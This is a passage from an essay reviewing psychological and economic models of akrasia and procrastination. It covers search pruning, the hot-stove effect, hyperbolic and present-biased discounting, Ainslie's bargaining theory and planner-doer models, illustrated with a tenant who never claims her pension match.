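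Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, explain the same behaviour without a reflex. In their model, a planner has a rough stored estimate of what lies at the end of each path she has considered. She looks a step further only when the chance of changing her mind for the better is worth the time it takes. For a path *i* that is not currently her favourite, the value of looking is

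$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_i^{*},\mu_{\text{best}})]-\mu_{\text{best}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the estimated value of her favourite path and $\mu_i^{*}$ is what her estimate for path *i* would become after looking.

Suppose her favourite path is worth 0, and another path begins with a loss and then leads somewhere she knows little about. Her best guess is that the rest of that path is worth nothing, but looking would shift her guess up or down, with a standard deviation of 50 pence. If the shifts are normally distributed, looking past a loss of 20 pence is worth about 11.5 pence to her, looking past a loss of 70 is worth 1.8, and looking past a loss of 140 is worth 0.04. If looking takes time that she values at 2 pence, she should look past the loss of 20 and stop at the other two. She may then miss a gain of 140 behind the loss of 70, but given what she knew, it wasn't worth checking.

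This model fits people less well on short sequences. With two moves there are only four sequences, and the simulated planner nearly always finds the best one, but people often passed it over if it included a large loss. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop searching when they expect to gain little from it, even if they have capacity to spare. They add that new experiments are needed to show whether people plan like this at all. One experiment could keep the loss the same and vary how good the outcomes after it usually are. If pruning is a reflex, people should prune equally often however good those outcomes are.

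### Pruning in depressed and healthy people

Volunteers in the 2012 experiment who reported slightly lower mood tended to prune more. Peter Dayan and Huys had proposed that people prone to depression rely heavily on pruning to avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities, and that this protection fails when they become depressed. If so, depressed people should prune less than healthy people.

*A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 30 depressed people who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned after large losses to about the same degree. The data were about 3.7 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, which is moderate evidence of no difference. More severely depressed participants did not prune less, although most cases were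 mild or intermediate.

The best model in this experiment didn't need the attraction to previously rewarding boxes, which weakens the evidence for that Pavlovian influence. It still needed a separate stopping probability for large losses. Participants weighted the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, the reverse of loss aversion.

Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that weighting and pruning are hard to separate in this task. If someone triples the weight of gains but gets past a large loss only 40% of the time, a gain just behind the loss counts for 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times its real size. It would count the same if she never pruned and weighted gains by 1.2. Only her choices about gains that don't follow a large loss can distinguish the two explanations.

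All the participants in this experiment faced the 140-pence loss, where pruning costs no money. The experiment therefore confirms that people prune, but it can't show whether they still prune when doing so costs them money. In the 2012 experiment, pruning cost money for only 31 volunteers.

### How a bad start ends learning

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but it will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, use the term "hot-stove effect" for the corresponding bias in learning. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. If they overestimate an option, they keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but if they underestimate it, they stop choosing it and never find out.

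An option that yields −1 with probability 0.6 and +4 with probability 0.4 averages −0.6 + 1.6 = +1 per trial. A learner tries it once and then repeats it only while her average result is above zero. There is a 60% chance that she gets −1 on her first try and stops. Even if she starts with +4, four losses in a row will bring her average down to zero and make her stop. Altogether, about 67% of learners abandon the option permanently.

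The mirror image of this option pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, so it is worth −1 per trial.

| | Good option | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| **Average value per trial** | +1 | −1 |
| **Learners whose first result is misleading** | 60% | 60% |
| **Learners who eventually abandon it** | 67% | 100% |

The same share of learners initially misjudge each option. But a learner who wrongly likes the bad option, the mirror image, keeps trying it until her average falls to zero or below, which takes about four trials in all. When learning ends, no one still chooses the bad option, but two thirds of learners avoid the good one.

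The learner could protect herself by trying the good option ten times before deciding. The chance that her average is zero or below after ten trials is only 17%. But if she faced the bad mirror-image option, ten compulsory trials would lose her 10 on average, compared with about 2.8 under her original rule. Denrell and March find the same trade-off more generally. Slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new activities, but it also makes them persist longer with bad ones.

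A bad start can bias a learner even if she doesn't give up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who tries an option twice, then ten more times if her average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option is worth zero on average, and its results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Her expected final average is −0.141, and it will be negative 58.7% of the time. Ten more results shrink an initial average of +1 to an expected 1/6, but one more result shrinks an initial average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

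More careful reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for how little evidence they have, are unbiased on average. But if prior beliefs and results are normally distributed, and learners sample more of whatever looks good early on, more than half of them will rate their option below the average for its kind. A minority with high ratings balances them out. So a part of the tenant could learn about as well as possible and still probably underrate what it has rarely tried.

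### Evidence for the hot-stove effect

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, show how the effect arises in standard model-free learning. Their simulated learners choose between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learners end up preferring the safe option, even though it pays less on average, whenever *α*(*β* + 1) is above 2, where *α* is the learning rate and *β* is how strongly the learner favours whichever option currently has the higher stored value. If *β* is 3, this happens when *α* is above 0.5, which means the latest result counts for more than all earlier ones together.

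The researchers also ran online experiments with 585 people. Many had learned to avoid risks worth taking, but modest influence from other people's choices led groups to take more of these risks. Seeing others choose an option can prompt a person who has given up on it to try it again, which gives her a chance to correct her estimate of its value. People fill in pension forms privately, so they rarely get such prompts.

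*Hot Stove Effect*, an online overview of the research, gives examples from outside the laboratory. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. People also tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are, and someone who avoids strangers because she distrusts them has little chance of learning that she is wrong. The managers' behavior is weaker evidence, since they may have learned something true about risk.

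Missing information is also only part of the explanation. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people made repeated choices while the value of an option changed. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they chose the better option 44% of the time if the value was rising and 67% if it was falling. The hot-stove effect predicts this gap, because people don't notice improvement in an option they have stopped choosing. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%, so the extra information removed only about half the gap.

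### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Successful avoidance can also prevent a person from learning that a danger has passed. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had learned to expect a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave them a way to escape and, at the same time, switched off the shocks. The animals escaped faster and faster over the next 20 trials and kept avoiding the place for many more. It took about 270 trials before they stayed past the moment when the shock used to come.

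Eric is in a similar position. His protector makes him agree to every request, so he hardly ever refuses and can't discover that refusing has become safe. But the rodents' behaviour suggests that his protector should eventually weaken by itself, especially since agreeing takes up whole evenings. If it doesn't weaken, something other than a lack of evidence must be maintaining it.

Because the tenant pays her rent on time, she also never learns how her landlord would react to a late payment, but in this case her caution is probably justified. *Predator or provider?* models wild animals that meet both dangerous and harmless people. Animals that give a lot of weight to their latest encounter learn to avoid people altogether, and then can't learn that most are harmless. But if even a few people are hunters, avoiding everyone may still be worthwhile.

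### Imagining the best and the worst

Pruning and the hot-stove effect both cause people to miss gains that come with losses. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, propose a shortcut that treats gains and losses alike. They assume that people evaluate an action by imagining some of its possible outcomes, and ask which ones people should imagine when they have time for only a few.

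The obvious method is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability. In Russian roulette, a player has a five in six chance of surviving with a small thrill and a one in six chance of dying. If she imagined outcomes in these proportions, she would need 51 simulations to have a 99.99% chance of considering her death. For a disaster with a one in a million chance, she would need almost 700,000 simulations to have an even chance of considering it.

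Lieder and colleagues show that, to make her estimates as stable as possible, she should imagine outcome *o* with a probability

$$q(o)\propto p(o)\,\bigl|\Delta u(o)-\mathbb{E}[\Delta U]\bigr|$$

where *p*(*o*) is the outcome's real probability, Δ*u*(*o*) is how much better or worse it would leave her than not acting, and 𝔼[Δ*U*] is the average of these changes. She therefore imagines an outcome more often the further it is from the average, in either direction. She then gives less weight to the outcomes she has over-represented, which partly corrects for the distortion. The estimate still has some bias, but it varies much less from one occasion to the next.

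When an action has only two possible outcomes, the formula gives each a probability of one half, however unlikely one of them is. The roulette player would then need 14 simulations instead of 51. With more outcomes, the formula gives the ordinary ones very little probability. If an action has a 98% chance of +1, a 1% chance of −100 and a 1% chance of +100, she should imagine the −100 about 50% of the time, the +100 about 49% and the +1 about 1%.

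Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested how much extreme outcomes influence people who learn from experience. Participants clicked on pictures of doors and saw how many points each door brought. One group chose between losing 4 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 40, and took the risk 79% of the time. When the same amounts were gains, the group took the risk only 24% of the time. In both cases they behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

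In another group, the rare outcome was 0, which was not extreme, and participants neglected it even more. Participants therefore paid extra attention to extreme outcomes, both gains and losses, as Lieder and colleagues predict. But this only partly offset their neglect of rare events, which was a much larger effect. Participants who risked losing 40 points rather than give up 4 resemble a householder who goes without flood insurance.

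### Which parts of the pattern the mechanisms explain

The entries below are inferences from the models to everyday cases, since none of these experiments involved rent, pensions or insurance.

| | Pruning after large losses | Hot-stove effect | Utility-weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding a harm suffered before** | Yes, if it is large | Yes | Yes, if it is extreme |
| **Neglecting a benefit that takes a small effort to claim** | No | Yes, if similar efforts went badly | No |
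| **Not acting after an explanation** | No | Yes | No clear prediction |
| **Signing up eventually** | Yes, but too soon | Only with some random choice or outside influence | Yes, but too soon |
| **Going without flood insurance** | No clear prediction | Yes | No |
| **Buying lottery tickets** | No clear prediction | No | Yes |

The experiments count against pruning as an explanation for the pension form. Filling in the form is a small loss followed by a large gain, much like losing 20 pence to gain 140, which volunteers accepted 90% of the time. Pruning would explain the tenant's behaviour better if she dreaded the form, as some people dread opening a bill. Even then, a friend should be able to get her to fill it in by telling her the total gain, because that would do the search for her. And if her search stopped at the loss on 60% of evenings, independently each time, the chance of it stopping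 there ten evenings in a row would be only 0.6%.

Utility-weighted sampling also has trouble explaining how long the delay lasts. If there is an 80% chance that her employer will accept the form, the tenant would imagine a rejection half the time rather than a fifth of the time. That might put her off for an evening or two, but it doesn't explain a delay of nine years. Utility-weighted sampling explains lotteries much better, because the jackpot comes to mind far more often than its probability warrants.

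The hot-stove effect wrongly predicts that most lottery players will stop, because they lose at first. It fits flood insurance well. A householder who buys cover and sees no flood has paid for nothing, so she lets the policy lapse, whereas going without cover seems to work every year until there is a flood. The same process can explain why the tenant keeps up with her rent but avoids forms unless there is a penalty. Falling behind with the rent went badly once, and forms have usually been tedious and brought her little.

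This explanation works only if the tenant's experience with other forms makes her less likely to fill in the pension form, which can be tested. If she received a quick and generous rebate for filling in an unrelated form, she should become more likely to fill in the pension form, even though she had learned nothing new about pensions.

None of these mechanisms produces akrasia by itself. A learner who abandons a good option believes it is bad, and a planner who never looks past a loss doesn't judge the gain that follows it worth having.

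The planning task could show whether people also avoid a loss that they judge worth accepting. Just before volunteers choose, researchers could ask them to add up both routes and say which is better. Volunteers who had missed the better route only because they pruned it should now take it. If some volunteers named the route through the loss of 70 as better, knew they could take it, and still chose the other, the loss would be affecting their choice as well as cutting their search short.

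## How near rewards beat distant ones

None of the mechanisms so far depends on delay, yet the tenant's film starts tonight and her pension is decades away. People often take a smaller reward because it comes sooner. The best-known description of this behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has a present value of

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, which is far too impatient for most adults but keeps the arithmetic simple. Someone can have 50 on a certain day or 100 five days later.

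| Days until the 50 is due | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| **4** | 10 | 10 |
| **0** | 50 | 16.7 |

Until four days before the 50 is due, she prefers to wait for the 100. After that she prefers the 50, although neither reward has changed. Exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each day of delay, never produces such a reversal. At 10% a day, the 100 is worth 59 on the day the 50 becomes available, so she would still wait for the 100. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so she would prefer the 100 then too.

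Hyperbolic curves fit the choices of children and many animals, but in studies of adults choosing between sums of money, exponential curves fit about half of the adults better.

If the tenant's judgement follows the discounted values, this reversal is just a change of mind. She is akratic only if the discounted values set the strength of the bids while her judgement keeps the ranking she had when the rewards were further away.

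### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases his theory of willpower on hyperbolic discounting. He describes a person as a marketplace of interests, learned processes that compete for control and that he names after the rewards they pursue. An interest in a larger, later reward has to last through the period when the person values a smaller, earlier one more. She can keep her attention off the temptation, which Ainslie calls suppression, but this takes effort and tends not to last. She can also use what he calls resolve, which works by changing what she believes is at stake.

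Suppose she faces the same choice every day for a week, between 50 at once and 100 two days later, again with *k* at 1. Today's 50 beats today's 100, which is worth only 33.3. But if she had to make all seven choices together, the seven smaller rewards would be worth 129.6 to her and the seven larger ones 132.9, so she would choose to wait every time. (Grouping the choices makes no difference to an exponential discounter, because she ranks every pair in the same way.)

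Taking the 50 today and being patient from tomorrow is worth even more to her, at 149.6. But tomorrow, a plan of the same kind will tempt her again.

Ainslie thinks people escape this trap with personal rules, which make each choice a precedent. If taking the 50 today would convince her that she will take it every day, she again compares 129.6 with 132.9, and she waits. He compares the same person on different days to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by cheating but both do better over time by cooperating.

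A thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso isolates the effect of precedent. An angel visits a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If the angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a strong reason to refuse only while her future smoking is in doubt, because of what she would learn about herself by smoking this cigarette.

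The theory fits the tenant's rent payments. Rent has a due date, so paying late would clearly break a rule she has kept for nine years. The pension form has no due date, so she can leave it in the drawer on any given evening without breaking a rule, and being tired is always a fair excuse.

Failures can also set precedents. Ainslie describes a student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class. If she concludes "I can't talk in class", she can stop trying, and further failures won't undermine her confidence in other situations. The tenant may have decided in the same way that she is hopeless with optional forms, which would protect her belief that she is reliable about rent.

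There is little direct evidence for this bargaining. Experiments that group choices together have made people only somewhat more patient. In 2019 Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Before the first session, participants showed little awareness that how much they did in it would change what they expected of themselves in the second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably weren't treating their plans as resolutions. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath give him better support. They report no urge to smoke that day and strong urges at other times, as one would expect if a rule with no exceptions takes little effort to keep.

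In 2021 Ainslie restated the theory to include suppression and habit as well as resolve, and twenty-six commentators replied. He argued that resolve need not take effort. *Resolve is always effortful* (Massin and Gauchot, 2021) accepts his distinction between resolve and suppression but rejects that claim. *Willpower is overrated* questions how much willpower achieves in daily life, because in some studies people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, asks how people choose the right form of willpower for each situation, which the theory does not explain.

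A more basic objection is that Ainslie has misidentified the problem willpower solves. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues that he gives too much weight to delay and too little to uncertainty, because animals in the wild rarely meet choices that differ only in timing. A later reward is also less certain to arrive, so an animal that seems impatient may just be avoiding a risk. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) found no apparent disagreement among commentators that people discount hyperbolically, though some thought other models would make the same predictions. He answers that animals also discount hyperbolically in repeated trials where the delays last only seconds. Those trials show that delay can matter in a laboratory, but they don't show how much of everyday temptation it explains.

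### One person as a crowd

If a person is a series of selves with different interests, she might have the same problem as a group whose members each do what suits them and leave everyone worse off. The online essay *Akrasia as a collective action problem* develops this comparison. At bedtime Maud sets her alarm for six, and in the morning she hits the snooze button again and again. The Maud who gets up at six would bear all the discomfort of doing so, while the Mauds of the rest of the day would get the benefits. Staying in bed is therefore like a factory's pollution, which saves the owner money and harms the neighbours.

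The comparison suggests some remedies. Maud can forbid herself to lie in, as a government might ban a pollutant. She can bargain with herself, promising a hot shower or a good breakfast if she gets up on time. She can also ask a friend to hold her to it.

Economists' standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the harm, but the essay's author could not find an equivalent for Maud. This is probably because a tax has to fall on the polluter and not the neighbours, and all the Mauds share a body and a bank account. Readers of the essay noticed that it is similarly hard to punish only the self that deserves it. One also doubted that the parts of a brain are capable enough to negotiate.

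Another difference is that Maud in the afternoon can't act against her morning self the way neighbours can sue a factory, because the morning has passed. Ainslie's version avoids this problem because the penalty for a lapse is immediate loss of confidence in what she will do later.

The comparison also leaves out the judgement that makes an act akratic, which is that one ought to be doing something else. A factory owner who pollutes may be content with his decision, and Maud may be content to stay in bed at six o'clock. To stay in bed while judging that she ought to get up, she needs two conflicting processes at the same moment, and successive selves exist only one at a time.

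### Putting it off until tomorrow

Economists often replace the hyperbolic curve with a simpler one that has a single step. A payoff *u* counts in full if it comes now, and counts as

$$\beta\,\delta^{t}u$$

if it comes *t* periods later. Ordinary exponential discounting is the *δ* part. Present bias is the extra factor *β*, which is below 1 and applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. With *β* = 1/2 and *δ* = 1, immediate costs and rewards count double, and all later ones count the same as each other.

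The economist George Akerlof used this idea to explain why he had failed for months to post a parcel. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) turns his story into a route-finding problem. Suppose posting the parcel takes 6 units of trouble, each day's delay adds 1, and immediate trouble counts double. Posting it today feels like 12. Posting it tomorrow feels like 8, which is 2 for today's delay and 6 for the posting. So he waits, and the next day he faces the same comparison. If he has to send it within thirty days, he waits until the deadline and goes through 36 units of trouble instead of 6.

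Kleinberg and Oren represent any such project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps that take effort. At each point, the person finds the route to the goal that seems to take the least effort when the next step counts double. He takes one step along it, then recalculates. One of their examples has three routes, two of which, B and C, share their first step.

| | Costs of the steps | True total | How it looks at the start | How the rest looks after one step |
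|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 36 | |
| **Route B** | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| **Route C** | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 34 | 20 |

He sets out on route B, switches to route C after one step, and pays 26 when he could have paid 20. At every point he correctly finds the route that looks cheapest from there, but he wrongly assumes that he will still want to follow it after the next step.

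The waste can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the task takes 1 unit of effort at first and 50% more each day. Doing it today always feels like twice today's effort, while doing it tomorrow feels like one and a half times today's effort, so he waits. After ten days the task takes about 58 units, and after twenty about 3,325. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any large graph with exponential waste contains a large copy of the parcel problem, in which the person can finish at any stage but can also put it off.

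They also show how a deadline can help. A student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one, and 9 with both. Finishing the course is worth 16 units to her. She does nothing in the first week, planning to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 8 + 4 = 12, and leaving both until the end feels like 2 + 9 = 11, so she waits. In the last week, doing both feels like 18, which is more than the course is worth, and she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one then and the other in the third.

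Everyone in these examples is naive, meaning they expect to be free of present bias from tomorrow. Suppose instead that the man with the parcel knows he will feel the same every day. Waiting *d* days seems to cost 7 + *d*, while posting the parcel now feels like 12, so he will never accept a delay of more than five days. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove more generally that if immediate costs count *b* times as much as later ones, a person who knows this about himself never incurs more than *b* times the lowest possible cost.

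With rewards, the result is reversed. For example, a drinker who counts immediate pleasure double might own a bottle of wine that is worth 1 today and improves by half every year for ten years. If she is naive about her bias, she drinks it in the ninth year and enjoys 38 of a possible 58. If she foresees her bias, she knows she wouldn't wait from the ninth year to the tenth, so in the eighth she would drink the wine rather than wait for the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so she drinks it today for 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that naive people always get at least 1/*b* of the best possible reward, while people who foresee their own bias may get almost nothing.

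So self-knowledge protects people much better from letting costs mount than from giving up growing rewards. This may help explain why some employees cash out a pension when they change jobs, but it doesn't explain why the tenant never claimed hers.

A part of a person that clings to past effort looks irrational by itself, but it can improve the result by partly correcting for another part that cares too much about the present. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, consider a student who reaches the last week of a course with two of three projects left. Doing both feels like 20 and passing is worth 17.5, so present bias alone would make her quit. But she also hates to waste the work she has already done, so quitting would feel like a loss of 3. Going on feels like a loss of only 2.5, so she finishes.

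Present bias explains the neglected pension match better than loss aversion did. The average loss of $507 a year among the employees over 59½ comes to about $1.39 a day. A naive person compares doing the paperwork today with doing it tomorrow, not with never doing it. If today's trouble counts double, she will wait whenever the paperwork is worse than losing $1.39, and she can keep waiting for years. This explanation holds even though these employees could have withdrawn the money without waiting for retirement.

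It is harder to believe that the tenant has remained naive for nine years, expecting on more than three thousand evenings that she would complete the form the next evening. If she foresaw her own delays and the form were as much trouble as losing $20, she would put it off for about two weeks at most. People make the same hopeful plan many times, but probably not every night, so on many evenings she may not think about the form.

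### Patient but short-sighted

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that a person who can't see far ahead will discount future rewards hyperbolically even if she cares equally about every moment. Her choices can therefore look like those of someone who cares less about the future.

Their agent estimates how good a future event will be by imagining it. The result is a signal

$$s_t=u_t+\varepsilon_t$$

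where $u_t$ is the true value of an event *t* days away and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. Errors average out to zero, but more distant events are harder to imagine, so the variance of the error is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$, which grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows from experience that events of this kind have an average value *μ* and a variance $\sigma_u^2$. If all these quantities are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives her best estimate as

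$$\mathbb{E}[u_t\mid s_t]=\mu+D(t)\,(s_t-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

The noisier the signal, the less she relies on it and the closer her estimate stays to the average. When *μ* is zero, her estimates average $u_t/(1+\alpha t)$, the hyperbolic formula with *α* in place of *k*. If *α* is 1 per day, she estimates a reward of 100 in five days at 16.7 on average and takes the 50 instead. She is trying to get the most she can and sensibly allowing for how poorly she can foresee future rewards, though an observer would call her impatient.

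Her preferences also reverse, though less neatly. If the true values of such rewards have a standard deviation of 50, about 54% of agents like her will choose the 100 when they decide ten days ahead, but only about 4% will when the 50 is available immediately. The reversal comes from a change in what they can see, so they have no reason to restrict their future choices the way someone with a self-control problem might.

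On this theory, impatience is partly a product of limited computation. If the agent imagines the future several times independently and averages the results, the variance of her error is divided by the number of attempts. Six attempts would cut *α* from 1 to 1/6 and raise her average estimate of the reward of 100 from 16.7 to 54.5, so she would usually wait. Whether the extra thinking is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes, as with any other choice of decision method.

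Distant harms seem smaller in the same way. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving would do her 2 units of harm and hitting this pothole would do 4, but the average pothole does only 1. If the variance of her error in judging the harm is nine times the variance among potholes, she moves her estimate only a tenth of the way from the average to what she sees. Her estimate will typically be 1.3, so she doesn't swerve. This fits the way people neglect pensions and distant dangers but pay the rent promptly.

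The exact curve depends on the assumption that the variance grows in proportion to the delay. If it grew exponentially, the same reasoning would give exponential discounting. The estimates also move towards the average for that kind of event, which needn't be zero. If it is above zero, a smaller-than-average benefit will look better from a distance than close up.

Gabaix and Laibson's agent is not akratic, because the estimate that guides her action is also her judgement. The tenant could be akratic if one part of her has a noisy picture of her life at seventy, and so bids weakly for filling in the form, while her considered judgement draws on the leaflet that explains the match.

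### Impatience or poor foresight?

If people merely fail to foresee the future clearly, they should become more patient when they can see it better. Gabaix and Laibson collect a good deal of evidence that they do. People choose more patiently when the stakes are high or when they have to think for an hour before deciding, and less patiently when another task takes up their attention. In an experiment by Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer, older American workers learned how much their state pension would grow if they retired later, and their labour supply over the next year rose by four percentage points. Monkeys act as if a reward loses 10% of its value every second in an abstract computer task, but they discount very little when a task with the same timing resembles foraging.

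Much of this evidence fits other theories too. An hour's thought may improve a person's resistance to temptation as well as her forecasts, and a distracting task may weaken that resistance. Some evidence also counts against the theory. When Choi and colleagues explained the pension match to employees, contributions hardly changed. Perhaps the explanation made the sum clear but didn't make having the money easier to imagine.

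A cleaner test removes the delay but keeps the difficult calculation. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value delayed payments, and also immediate payments whose size they had to work out by similar arithmetic. For example, a payment might start at $100, shrink by 4% twelve times, and be paid today, so it is worth about $61 to everyone, however patient they are. Participants' valuations of the immediate payments nevertheless showed almost the same hyperbolic pattern as their valuations of the delayed ones. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex.

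This pattern can appear when people find the value of a delayed reward hard to work out and stay close to a middling answer. Suppose $100 loses 4% of its value each month, so it is worth $96 after one month and about $38 after twenty-four. Someone who answers halfway between the correct value and $50 will say $73 and $44. She seems to discount by 27% in the first month but by only about 2% a month after that.

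Enke and Graeber, who also studied choices over time, found that people who felt unsure of their answers were much more likely to follow expert advice. That is hard to explain if their choices simply reflected a preference for getting money sooner, since an expert can correct a calculation but has no special knowledge of someone's preferences.

These results show that hyperbolic choices about money are poor evidence of hyperbolic preferences, but not that present bias is an illusion. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023), an earlier version of the research, examines which methods of measuring present bias are distorted by complexity. As Enke and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have questioned whether choices about money measure time preferences at all. A person can spend money whenever she likes, but she feels the effort of filling in a form while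 she does it.

Some evidence also suggests that people can choose impatiently without misjudging what the rewards are worth. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Their volunteers then took smaller, immediate rewards more often, although they valued the rewards just as before. If the disruption had only made the future harder to foresee, those valuations should have changed too. This is closer to akrasia than a preference reversal is, because the volunteers chose differently without valuing the rewards differently. But a person can value two rewards accurately without having judged which would be better to take.

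## Why the far-sighted part cannot simply take control

Part of the tenant can picture the pension well enough for her to tell a friend, "I should fill in the form tonight." If that part could turn off her interest in films for half an hour, she would finish the form. Several theorists have asked why people can't do this, and most answer that self-control has drawbacks.

### Minsky's argument against a master switch

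*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a long passage from *The Society of Mind* in which Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, describes trying to concentrate on a problem while growing bored and sleepy. He imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it first. This made him angry enough to keep working for a while, even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem.

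Minsky wondered why he needed the fantasy. He calls the parts of a mind "agencies", and the agency Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep because it couldn't do so directly. People who could turn off sleep would wear out their bodies, and people who could turn on anger at will would be fighting all the time. A species whose members could switch off hunger or pain would soon be extinct. Minsky concludes that evolution removed the direct connections, so people have to find roundabout ones, such as making themselves angry by picturing something infuriating.

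This argument holds even if Work's estimates are sensible. On any one night, another hour at the desk may well be worth more than the hour of sleep it replaces. Someone who compared the two separately each night could stay up every time, because exhaustion builds up too slowly to affect any single comparison. Other people also pose a risk. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, Alexander points out that a clever speaker can talk someone's reasoning into almost anything, and that instinct then protects the person from acting on it.

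Minsky's argument works better for sleep and hunger than for films, since nobody would die from being able to turn off an interest in films. He could reply that evolution had no way to give people control over that interest alone. Even so, people do fast, sit still for dentists and work night shifts, so they evidently have some control over even the best-protected drives, though it is limited. This suggests that the far-sighted part is held back more by the unpleasantness of using that control than by a lack of it.

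### The planner, the doer and the dual self

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person behaves as if she had two sets of preferences. A "planner" cares about her whole life, but a "doer" who cares only about the present chooses what she does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, notes that such people may fail to carry out their best plan even if they can compute it.

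Thaler and Shefrin compare the planner to the owner of a firm who has to work through a manager. An owner can change the manager's incentives or restrict what the manager may do. Similarly, a planner can make the doer feel guilty about lapses, or put money where the doer can't reach it. As evidence, they point to savings schemes that are hard to explain otherwise. For example, Americans used to put money into Christmas clubs, which paid little or no interest and kept the money out of reach until December. Someone without a self-control problem would have done better with an ordinary account.

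Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave restraint an explicit price in 2006. In their model, a long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about its own moment. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but this uses up some utility. In the simplest version the cost is

$$\kappa\,(u_{\max}-u)$$

where *u* is the immediate pleasure of what the person does, $u_{\max}$ is the pleasure of the most tempting thing she could have done, and *κ* is the price of restraint.

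For example, a drinker with a bottle of wine at home would get 10 units of pleasure from drinking it tonight and 4 from abstaining, and *κ* is 0.5. If she abstains, she loses 6 units of pleasure and restraint uses up another 3 (0.5 × 6), so abstaining is worthwhile only if its later benefits exceed 9. She would also give up as much as 3 units to keep the bottle out of the house, even on a night when she would have left it alone. If she could resist without effort, removing the bottle would gain her nothing.

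The model can also explain why people give in more easily when their minds are occupied. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people remembering a seven-digit number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering a two-digit number. Fudenberg and Levine can account for this by making restraint harder when the long-run self has other work to do.

They also predict that people will put off an unpleasant task for longer when restraint is harder. In an invented example, filling in the form would deprive the tenant each evening of between 0 and 20 units of pleasure, depending on what else she could be doing, with every amount equally likely. Each day's delay loses her 1 unit. If restraint took no effort, her best policy would be to wait for an evening when the form would deprive her of less than about 6.3 units, which would take about three evenings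 on average. If *κ* is 1, the threshold falls to about 4.5 and the average wait rises to between four and five evenings.

The wait grows only with the square root of 1 + *κ*, because the long-run self correctly foresees that restraint will be just as hard tomorrow and so has little to gain by waiting. For the wait to average nine years, the disutility of restraint would have to be about a million times the pleasure forgone. The difficulty of self-control explains a delay of a few days quite well, but a delay as long as the tenant's requires a further cause, such as the mistaken belief that restraint will be easier tomorrow.

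### Does willpower run out?

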